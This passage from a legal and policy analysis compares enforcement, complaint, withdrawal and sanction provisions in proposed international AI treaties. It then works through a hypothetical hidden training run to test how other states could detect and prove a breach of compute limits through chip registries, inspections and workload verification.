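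Most automatic inspections would take place at sites that nobody suspects, and each would give inspectors another chance to see trade secrets. Governments and companies would object to the expense and disruption, perhaps strongly enough to keep some states out of the treaty. Inspections chosen by list or lottery would also miss undeclared sites, as routine chemical inspections do. The drafters should therefore keep the right to demand an inspection anywhere, with a voting rule like the chemical treaty's, for the rare case in which A has good evidence and is willing to make the accusation.

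## What the draft AI treaties say about enforcement

No treaty in force limits the size of the AI models that companies or governments may train. Governments have signed one convention on AI, which deals mainly with human rights, and researchers have drafted or outlined treaties that would go much further. The most detailed of these takes its system of questions, deadlines and inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. None of the texts compared below would let one state take another to court without the other's agreement.

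The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). A year later, Wahl counted 16 countries and the EU as signatories in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The United States signed on the first day, but China has not signed. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. In mid-June 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed no date for entry into force for the EU, so the convention could not have taken effect before October.

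*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft treaty would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Its drafters call themselves "not well-versed in international law" and offer the text as an illustration.

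*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) outlines a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which states would pause a model only if experts found it too dangerous. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a limit on training compute and discusses how that limit should end.

| | Council of Europe convention | Superintelligence draft | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Finke's proposal |
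|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Allow no training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Pause any model that safety institutes judge an unacceptable risk | Keep training below a compute limit |
| Who may complain | Either side of a dispute | Any party | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who decides | No one, unless both sides agree | An Executive Council of 15 states | Safety institutes, on the level of risk | Not specified |
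| After a breach | Negotiation or another agreed method | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or "Protective Actions" | Each state enforces the treaty | Mainly damage to the violator's reputation |
| How a party leaves | About three months' notice | 12 months' notice, and its large chip clusters must go | Not specified | Four months' notice; the agreement lasts five years unless extended |

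### What each text forbids

State B could train a model of any size without breaking the Council of Europe convention. Article 3 excludes national defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. And no party has to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", provided they comply with international law. An outside body could ask whether a project really concerned national security, because the exemption lacks the trade agreement's phrase "which it considers necessary", which would let B decide that for itself. But "related to" is easy to satisfy, and the convention creates no body with the power to rule on the question.

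The superintelligence draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about two years to perform. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk above ten times that level. Under the draft, parties must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which can refuse or pause them. Scholefield and colleagues found that other proposals suggest thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

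A numerical limit makes a breach easier to define, but this draft lets the agency's Director-General change the limit immediately if delay would endanger security. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. A state alleging a breach would have to prove that the other state's training run exceeded the limit in force at the time, so the treaty should specify which limit applies to a run already under way when the limit changes.

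The draft deals well with two problems from the earlier cases. It treats unauthorised training that breaks the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, so A does not have to prove what B intended. Proof of intention was the issue that divided the judges in The Gambia's case. B also cannot issue itself a research permit, as Japan did for whaling, because exemptions require a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council.

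Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, government AI safety institutes would set the threshold above which models are tested, run the tests and decide whether the risk was acceptable. A state accusing another of a breach would need to show only that the institutes had found an unacceptable risk and that the other state had let development continue, not that the model was dangerous. But the most intrusive tests require security clearances and access to the model's inner workings, which an institute may get only for models developed in its own country. If that country's institute never finds an unacceptable risk, the country may never have a duty to pause. The treaty could avoid this by giving the decision to a panel drawn from several countries' institutes.

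### Making a state answer for its companies

Under the general rules on attribution, a company's training run rarely counts as the state's own act, so a treaty has to give B a duty concerning what others do. In the superintelligence draft, each party agrees "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that Yudkowsky co-founded, has proposed a separate agreement with a similar rule, described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The Council of Europe convention requires less. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party must address the risks but may choose between applying the convention's rules and taking "other appropriate measures".

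The choice of verb determines what A has to prove.

| Wording | What A must prove | B's likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| "A Party is responsible for any run above the limit on its territory" | The run took place and exceeded the limit | The facts are wrong |
| "Shall not permit" | The same, and probably that B knew or should have known | B did not know |
| "Shall ensure" | The same, and perhaps that B took too little care | B had an adequate licensing system |
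| "Shall take reasonable measures" | B did less than a careful government would have done | B had laws and inspectors, and no system catches everyone |

"Shall not permit" appears absolute, but permitting something ordinarily implies knowing about it. In 1949, ruling on Britain's claim against Albania over mines that had damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice described a state's duty not to allow its territory "knowingly" to be used against the rights of others. B would argue that the AI treaty implies the same limit, and A could reply that the drafters left out the word "knowingly".

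Under "shall ensure", B might also escape responsibility if it took enough care. In 2011 the law of the sea tribunal's seabed chamber concluded that a state which must ensure that the mining companies it sponsors obey the rules has to do its utmost, but need not succeed in every case. Only the first wording in the table holds B responsible regardless of what it knew or how much care it took.

If a treaty requires "reasonable measures", a court hearing A's complaint against B would have to examine B's regulators. A would need licence files, inspection records and perhaps staffing figures, nearly all of them in B's hands. A could still win if B had no licensing law at all. But when Bosnia sued Serbia, the International Court of Justice held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually takes place. If the drafters want A to be able to complain before anyone trains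 a forbidden model, they should specify that failing to take the measures is itself a breach.

The superintelligence draft uses both kinds of duty. Each party must "ensure" that every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips is in a facility declared to the agency. But it only has to make "reasonable efforts" to notice people assembling new clusters from loose chips. This division is fair because governments can find a large data centre much more easily than a few dozen chips. But B could try to use the weaker duty to excuse a breach of the stronger one, by arguing that it had monitored chip sales reasonably and that the forbidden run used chips it had missed. Adding one sentence to the treaty could rule out this defence: "Nothing in this paragraph limits a Party's responsibility for a training run above the limit."

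### Who hears the complaint

Article XI of the superintelligence draft lets any party raise a concern about another's compliance without showing an injury, a right Belgium had to go to court to establish. The other party must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the party that raised the concern may ask the Executive Council to adjudicate.

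The Council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states elected for two-year terms. Each would have one vote and none would have a veto, so the United States or China could be outvoted. The article on voting does not exclude the accused state, so B could vote on its own case if it had a seat. The Chemical Weapons Convention does exclude the accused state when its council votes on stopping an inspection.

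The inspection rules are also weaker than those in the chemical treaty, on which the drafters modelled them. A chemical inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Under the AI draft, at least eight of the fifteen council members would have to vote for an inspection, so governments that wanted to avoid offending B could block it by abstaining. B would also have to approve the inspectors. The agency would keep lists of approved inspectors, but the draft does not prevent B from removing names after A requests an inspection.

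A would have trouble getting evidence from the agency. The agency cannot share information about declared training runs unless it decides that one of them violates the treaty. It must then give every party enough information to judge for itself. A would therefore get the information only once it no longer needed to convince the agency. This rule protects trade secrets, but A would have to rely on its own intelligence when making the complaint. A small group of cleared experts from several parties could review the agency's files without releasing them to governments.

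MIRI's separate agreement would give the leading powers even more control. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve any training run large enough to need monitoring, and members of the agreement's Executive Council could veto the technical body's decisions. The United States and China could each stop the other's declared runs, but a council member accused of a violation might also be able to veto a finding against itself.

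The Council of Europe convention has a Conference of the Parties, which can recommend how to apply the convention and can help parties settle disputes. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. Under Article 29, parties to a dispute are to seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. One party could ask the Conference to discuss another's conduct, but it could not obtain a binding decision unless the other party had accepted a binding procedure.

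### Sanctions and military action

If the Executive Council in the superintelligence draft finds that a party has breached the treaty, it may require more monitoring, make that party give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It may also recommend Protective Actions, which range from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres. Article XII allows any party to act without waiting for a recommendation if there is "credible evidence" that another state is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the Council reviews it only afterwards.

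The most drastic remedy in any of these texts therefore has one of the lowest standards of proof. The Gambia needed "fully conclusive" evidence to obtain a declaration and reparation for the victims, while A could bomb a data centre on credible evidence. The drafters defend the article by arguing that states will act to protect themselves whatever a treaty provides, that clear warnings deter cheating, and that written conditions may reduce abuse. They chose short deadlines, hoping that parties would wait for a ruling before acting.

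The legal argument for these strikes is weak. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but a training run is not an attack, and its danger may be years away or may never materialise. Under Article 103, Charter obligations override those under any other treaty, so the parties cannot agree to set aside the ban on the use of force. An AI treaty could authorise sanctions and the loss of chips in advance with much less legal risk.

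Finke includes no such provision. He assumes that the great powers would face only minor material penalties and comply mainly to protect their reputations. A government's reputation suffers only if others believe it has broken the treaty, so even this mild form of enforcement depends on someone establishing the facts.

### Leaving the treaty

Most arms control treaties let a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The notice period is three months for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 90 days for the Chemical Weapons Convention and a year for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. A party may leave the Council of Europe convention at any time without giving a reason.

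Finke bases his four-month notice period for withdrawal on the time it takes to build a data centre. He imagines a state outside the agreement acquiring enough chips for a training run at the limit and beginning construction. The fastest frontier facility so far took about four months to build, so a party that gave notice when work began could resume larger runs before the outsider caught up. The notice period protects parties against outsiders but much less against one another. If State B already had large data centres, it could announce its withdrawal and start a forbidden run four months later, before State A had built anything comparable.

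The superintelligence draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that year, the departing state must cooperate with the agency in removing its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or making them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it would still be exposed to Protective Actions. These terms would prevent the outcome of the whaling dispute, in which Japan left on about six months' notice and resumed commercial hunting. But they may be harsh enough to keep governments from joining. A government determined to leave could also refuse to give up its chips, though refusing would be a breach while the treaty still bound it.

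Scholefield and colleagues' outline has no withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may leave such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. This rule would favour a state demanding compliance, but a state that wanted to leave would argue that a right to withdraw is implied, because no government gives up its most powerful technology for ever.

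Finke's agreement would also end for everyone after five years unless the parties agreed on conditions for relaxing it or extended it by two years. The Gambia's case took seven years, so a claim against B might outlast the agreement. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, however, Article 70 of the Vienna Convention preserves responsibility for breaches committed while it was in force. Finke acknowledges that, under a fixed term, developers who expected no renewal could use the final months to prepare for larger runs.

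### States that do not join

If State E stays outside the treaty and trains a model above the limit, State A cannot accuse it of a breach, however many other states have joined.

The proposals therefore try to deny outsiders the means to train such models. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition including the United States, China and their close allies could make frontier training elsewhere impractical because so few companies make the necessary equipment. The Dutch firm ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the leading AI processors. States outside the coalition could not buy chips, and parties would ban imports of AI services developed there. States that joined would get access to supervised computing power for useful purposes.

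The team acknowledges that researchers could move to states outside the coalition, and that companies there could undercut competitors that had to pay for safety measures. Better algorithms might also eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips. The team expects this to take many years, but that estimate is uncertain and the whole strategy depends on it.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a good precedent for restricting trade with outsiders. It banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with states that did not join, and almost every state eventually joined. An import ban on AI services could still breach World Trade Organization commitments if State E was a member. The parties would then have to justify the ban under an exception, perhaps the one for security.

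A treaty can also cover a party's companies when they work abroad. If a company from State C rented a data centre in State E, C might say that the training run was not "within its jurisdiction". The superintelligence draft forbids parties from assisting banned research, wherever it takes place, but its training limit has no equally clear rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to extend its criminal law to prohibited acts by its nationals anywhere. An AI treaty could do the same for nationals and companies, and A could then hold C responsible even though E had no obligation to A.

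### No draft mentions duties owed to every party

None of the four texts in the comparison mentions obligations *erga omnes partes* or states that each party owes its duties to all the others. Applying the doctrine to frontier AI is an inference from general law, and no court has ruled on it.

The inference is strongest for the superintelligence draft. Its parties would recognise that superintelligence developed anywhere "would be a threat to all Parties", which is close to defining a common interest. The preamble makes the treaty's stability depend on verifying everyone's compliance, which supports A's alternative argument that a serious breach injures every party. Each party would also have the right to complain and to take Protective Actions, which suggests that B owes its duties to each of them.

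B could answer that the drafters chose their remedies carefully and left out lawsuits. That would be a good argument against jurisdiction, which the draft does not give to any court, but it would do little to show that A lacks a legal interest in B's compliance, because Article XI would make little sense if B owed A nothing.

The Council of Europe convention protects human rights, so it resembles the Convention against Torture more than the other texts do. A court might well find that the convention's main duties are owed to every party. This would not help A challenge a secret training run, because the convention probably does not forbid one. Such a finding could matter if a government used AI to persecute its own citizens, since the other parties might then be the only states able to object.

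### A court, an agency or the great powers

The argument for a court comes mainly from general international law. Its supporters, including James Crawford, prefer that states defend common interests before judges rather than through pressure that only powerful governments can apply. In court, a small state does not need allies on a council, and the accused state cannot vote. The judges must give reasons, and their interim orders bind even a major power if it has accepted their jurisdiction. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues more broadly that urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI are needed in response to warnings from the heads of technology companies.

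Some proposals would have an international body oversee compliance. A post on Völkerrechtsblog argues that people in Nairobi can use a model trained in Silicon Valley within seconds, so no single state can regulate it effectively. The post favours an organisation run by governments, with a role for experts and civil society, to oversee compliance and help spread the technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to harmonise and monitor national rules, supported by a separate agreement on advanced chips. Scholefield and colleagues argue that inspections by an international body would also reduce suspicion between states.

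Others focus on the United States and China because those two countries could stop most frontier training. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each. Their second paper, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), holds that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. If they are right about the incentives, each country needs assurance about the other more than it needs a court. Some proposals go further and would give each side a technical key to the other's data centres, so that either could halt training by withholding its key. The MIRI Technical Governance Team similarly relies on controlling chips, which can delay a forbidden project before anyone has proved a breach.

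Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They start from AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which they think is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. That potential can support either side of the debate, because a government that expects a large military advantage has more reason to cheat on a treaty but also more to fear from a rival that cheats.

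The agency and the great powers could act faster than a court, since neither needs months of written pleadings. But if only the great powers enforced the treaty, the other parties would have no remedy if the United States and China both exceeded the limit or agreed to overlook each other's breaches. An agency that had to investigate any party's complaint would give smaller states some protection. Instead of deciding every allegation, a court could then rule on narrower questions, such as whether the agency had wrongly refused to investigate or had exceeded its powers.

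### Where governments stand

Governments are still far from accepting any of this. In September 2025 an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. In October 2026 the White House and leading companies published a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary path towards self-regulation. A company that broke it would not put the United States in breach of any duty to another state. China proposed a forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025, but accepting inspectors would be much harder.

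After presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026, the United States and China planned a dialogue on AI for September, although one report denied that it would take place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, did not expect the dialogue to produce a treaty but urged both sides to discuss slowing frontier AI development.

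*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, from the Brookings Institution, suggests a looser model. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings, each government had adopted this policy for its own reasons, and the two negotiated when and how to announce it. Such statements can be made quickly, but they seldom create legal duties. A public promise can bind the state that makes it, as the International Court of Justice held in 1974 after France declared it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the court looks for a clear intention to be bound, and a carefully worded summit statement would probably not show one.

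In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British law. If the compact consists only of principles, one state could cite it in a protest to another but could not claim that the other had broken a treaty.

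Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. Governments would then have little time to argue over "permit" and "ensure", so having a tested text ready would help. A weak agreement can precede a stronger one, as it did with the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required no specific cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. The Manchester Compact could prepare for a similar step by defining a reportable AI incident precisely enough for a later treaty to make reporting compulsory.

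## A hidden training run: what other parties could detect and prove

Suppose that States A and B have joined a treaty that forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the superintelligence draft. Each party must also declare its clusters of AI chips, and any party may complain about another's breach. A developer in B installs 1,000 chips in a building that B has not declared and starts training a model there.

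Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they average 40 per cent of that speed. The cluster then performs 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4). At that rate, the run reaches the limit in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Some proposals set higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, four of which state a strict limit: one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. At the speed assumed here, clusters of different sizes would reach those limits in the following times.

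| Chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

A limit of 10²⁷ would be much easier to police, because only a huge data centre could break it within a year, but it would also permit runs a thousand times larger. The run in B is small even by the standards of people who design verification methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

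Suppose A becomes suspicious on the tenth day. It could demand an inspection under rules like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, or give B 14 days' notice of a dispute and then sue. If the court took as long to issue an interim order as it did in The Gambia's case, the timeline would be as follows.

| Day | Share of the limit used | What A could have by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | A suspicion |
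| 16 | 55% | Inspectors in the building, if A knows the address and demands an inspection at once |
| 24 | 83% | A lawsuit |
| 26 | 90% | Inspectors in the building, if A first gives B ten days to answer a question |
| 29 | 100% | No court order yet |
| 97 | Over the limit for 68 days | An interim order, 73 days after the lawsuit |

A final judgment would take about three and a half years at the pace of Belgium's case and seven at the pace of The Gambia's.

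The International Court of Justice can move faster than this. In March 1999 Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, and the judges issued an order the next day without a hearing, though Arizona executed him anyway. But everyone knew the date of the execution and nobody denied that it would take place, whereas B would deny that it had a training run to stop.

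The date of the breach is also a problem. B does not exceed the limit until the 29th day, so inspectors who entered on day 16 would find a run that had used little more than half of the compute the treaty allows. At that stage, A would need to complain about the breach of another duty. The superintelligence draft requires parties to declare clusters and to report runs above 10²² FLOP in advance, a threshold this run would pass in about seven hours. B would breach both duties on the first day, and A could prove the failure to declare the cluster by counting chips.

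### Finding the building

A chip registry would record where each chip goes after it leaves the factory. If B had imported 1,000 more chips than it had declared, the registry would show the difference, but not where the undeclared chips were or what they were being used for. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because very few firms make the chips.

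A registry that started today would miss many chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, enough for a thousand clusters like the one in B. Smuggling adds to the problem. Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

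Some researchers are more optimistic. Rodriguez and Cox describe a plan for a verified agreement between the United States and China. According to the plan, about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. They argue that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That may be true, but B's developer can break a limit of 10²⁴ without keeping pace with the open projects. If the 99 per cent applied to the number of chips, the remaining 1 per cent would be about 200,000 chips. *Additional research for Plan A*, from the team behind the plan, reports "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects.

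Chips could also report their own location. In a ping-based check, trusted servers measure how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows the chip is near the server. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner that only this method and physical inspection, of those his team had reviewed, were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Scher and Thiergart warn that the check depends on a secret key inside the chip, and that anyone who extracted it could fake the location.

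The Chip Security Act, an American bill still before Congress in November 2026, would require some form of location check to prevent smuggling. The chip industry's American trade association called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Even if the bill passes, chips already in use may lack the necessary security.

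Satellites are good at finding large data centres. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks much like that of an ordinary commercial building. In a test, one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their estimate of what satellites can find rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

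Electricity records have the same weakness. The building in B would draw about one megawatt, and between 1,325 and 30,000 known data centres are at least that large. Other businesses also use power steadily day and night. The records would help A narrow a search, but B's utilities hold them.

A whistleblower could supply the address. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but think their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A project with 1,000 chips may involve only a small team. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, lists protection for employees as one of the main means of verification, because employees can confirm or contradict what their employers say.

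### Checking what the chips did

Once inspectors have the address, they can establish within hours that B failed to declare a cluster. Finding out whether the chips exceeded the training limit takes longer, because inspectors need the logs, the model files and access to the staff. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, without any new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked alongside a laboratory's staff, and could question them, would make an unapproved run extremely difficult to hide. This is plausible for a developer that the inspectors know about and visit every day, but such inspections would not help at a building they don't know about.

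Permanent monitoring devices could reduce the need for people on site. One type measures the electricity chips use. Scher and Thiergart doubted that power measurements could reliably separate training from other work if a government was trying to deceive inspectors, but a later test had better results. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compared the current supplied to a chip with a reference recording, and flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained prohibited training. A month-long run fills so many windows that missing one in a thousand would hardly matter. A corrupt reference recording is a greater danger because it can make the method fail without warning, so inspectors would need to control how the recording was made.

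Another device, a network tap, copies the data passing through a data centre's cables. Because the operator would not want inspectors to read this data, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording only a hash of it, a short code that changes if the data change. Inspectors can later ask the operator to show that the work it declared would have produced the same hashes. The proposal covers only data centres that inspectors already know about, so finding others would require different methods.

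Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. A cheat would have to pass every check to stay hidden. If one declared job in a hundred were false, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. But neither side would want to send its models to a computer that the other controls. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that would need a data centre verified by both sides, as well as special hardware in the data centres under inspection.

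A mismatch would not prove that B had cheated. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft describing one such system, points out that a failed check may come from a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. The system deters nobody if B can dismiss every alarm as a malfunction, but the treaty will collapse if A treats every malfunction as a breach. The draft suggests the parties agree beforehand on a series of increasingly detailed investigations that ends with a finding of error or malice.

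Compute accounting combines these methods. The operator records what its chips did, inspectors confirm as much of the record as they can, and the unconfirmed remainder must be too small for a forbidden run. A run at the limit takes about 694,000 chip-hours (1,000 chips for 29 days). A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to confirm more than 90 per cent of those hours. With 100,000 chips, they would have to confirm more than 99 per cent. They would also have to add up the unconfirmed chip-hours from month to month, because a run can be spread over several months.

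A limit on training may be especially hard to check. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, considers this arguably more demanding than checking that a data centre does only inference, which means running finished models, and uses only permitted models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports progress on cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular response. The company thinks these could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. They could support B's claim that some of its chips were answering users' questions, but they would provide no evidence about the chips for which B offered no proofs.

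| Method | What it could show about the run in B | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | B has 1,000 more chips than it declared | Possible for new chips; incomplete for old ones |
| Satellite and power data | Probably only a list of candidate buildings | In use, but weak below about 10,000 chips |
| Inspections | The chips are there, and perhaps what they did | Ready if B lets inspectors in |
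| Devices in chips or networks | What the chips did after installation | Prototypes and tests |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work was real | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | The address, the purpose and the people responsible | Ready, but nobody can count on one |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could eventually have six largely independent ways to verify compliance, but that cheats could probably get around the device-based ones until much more research is done. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues) still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.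 With better devices, the data centres could be switched back on.

### Gaps in the limit itself

Even perfect knowledge of what happened in the building might not reveal the whole run, because chips in several places can work on the same model. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres. They favour limiting how much data can flow between a group of chips and the outside, so that the group can answer questions in text but cannot contribute efficiently to a larger run. The treaty's wording has to cover dispersed runs too. If 400 of the chips were in B and 600 in State C, neither country would have hosted a run above the limit. The drafters could define a run by the model it produces and forbid each party to allow any part of a run on its territory if the whole run exceeds the limit.

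A fixed limit also becomes too lax as researchers find more efficient ways to train. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, then after three years a run at the limit would produce a model that once took eight times as much computing. The treaty's agency could lower the limit, but that would make breaches harder to find. If the limit were 10²³ FLOP, someone with 100 chips could breach it in 29 days, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of that size has no distinctive outward sign.

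The alternative is to restrict the research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking such restrictions, grouped by whether they target covert projects, declared high-risk organisations, the use of declared chips or the spread of the technology. But a better training method is an idea, which a researcher can memorise and take out of a laboratory. To prove that B had broken a research ban, A would probably need evidence from people or documents.

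Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training run, by training it further on selected tasks, connecting it to other software or giving it more time to work on each answer. B's developer could stop the main run just below the limit and improve the model afterwards. The superintelligence draft separately limits later training to 10²³ FLOP. The other two methods involve no training, so no limit on training compute would cover them. Periodically testing what the finished model can do would be a better safeguard.

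That test has to apply to models the developer keeps for itself. If the treaty required tests only before release, B's developer could use an untested model for its own research indefinitely, with no customers or outside researchers to notice what it could do. The working draft on verification gives the example of a rule that would require approval before any deployment, including a purely internal one.

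Finally, someone may copy the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. If a court ordered B to delete the model, inspectors could watch the developer erase one copy but could not establish that no other existed. Copying also allows a state to have a dangerous model it did not train. If thieves took the model to State D, D would have broken no limit on training. The ban on keeping or using a forbidden model should therefore apply to every party, whoever trained it.

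### What Corfu Channel would let A infer

If B kept inspectors out, A would have to rely on indirect evidence. The leading case on such evidence is *Corfu Channel*, Britain's suit over the mines in Albanian waters that damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors in October 1946. Britain could not show who had laid the mines or produce direct evidence that Albania had known about them.

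In 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state's control of its territory does not in itself prove that the state knew of an unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But because that control often keeps direct evidence out of the victim's reach, the court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt", and they would carry special weight if a series of connected facts led logically to a single conclusion.

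Albania had kept a close watch on the channel and had fired towards British warships there in May 1946. Naval experts appointed by the Court visited the coast and reported that lookouts would have noticed anyone laying the mines. Albania had not warned shipping and did not investigate thoroughly after the explosions. The judges concluded by eleven votes to five that Albania must have known of the minefield and was responsible for the damage.

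A would start from a weaker position than Britain, because everyone agreed that mines had exploded and the judges had to infer only what Albania knew. A would be asking judges to infer that a training run had happened, as well as what B knew about it. A might show that 1,000 chips were missing from the registry, that a building in B had begun to draw a steady megawatt, and that specialists in training large models had gone to work there. B could answer that the chips were serving customers or training several small models. Even if B admitted to a single run, it could say that the run had lasted 20 days, which at the assumed speed would be only 69 per cent of the limit.

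The same evidence would make a strong case that B had failed to declare a cluster, because none of those answers explains why the chips were not in the register. A should make that its main claim and the alleged breach of the training limit its second. The drafters can help by attaching serious consequences to undeclared clusters. If the penalty for hiding a data centre is much lighter than the penalty for exceeding the limit, a government that has exceeded the limit will hide the data centre and accept the lighter penalty.

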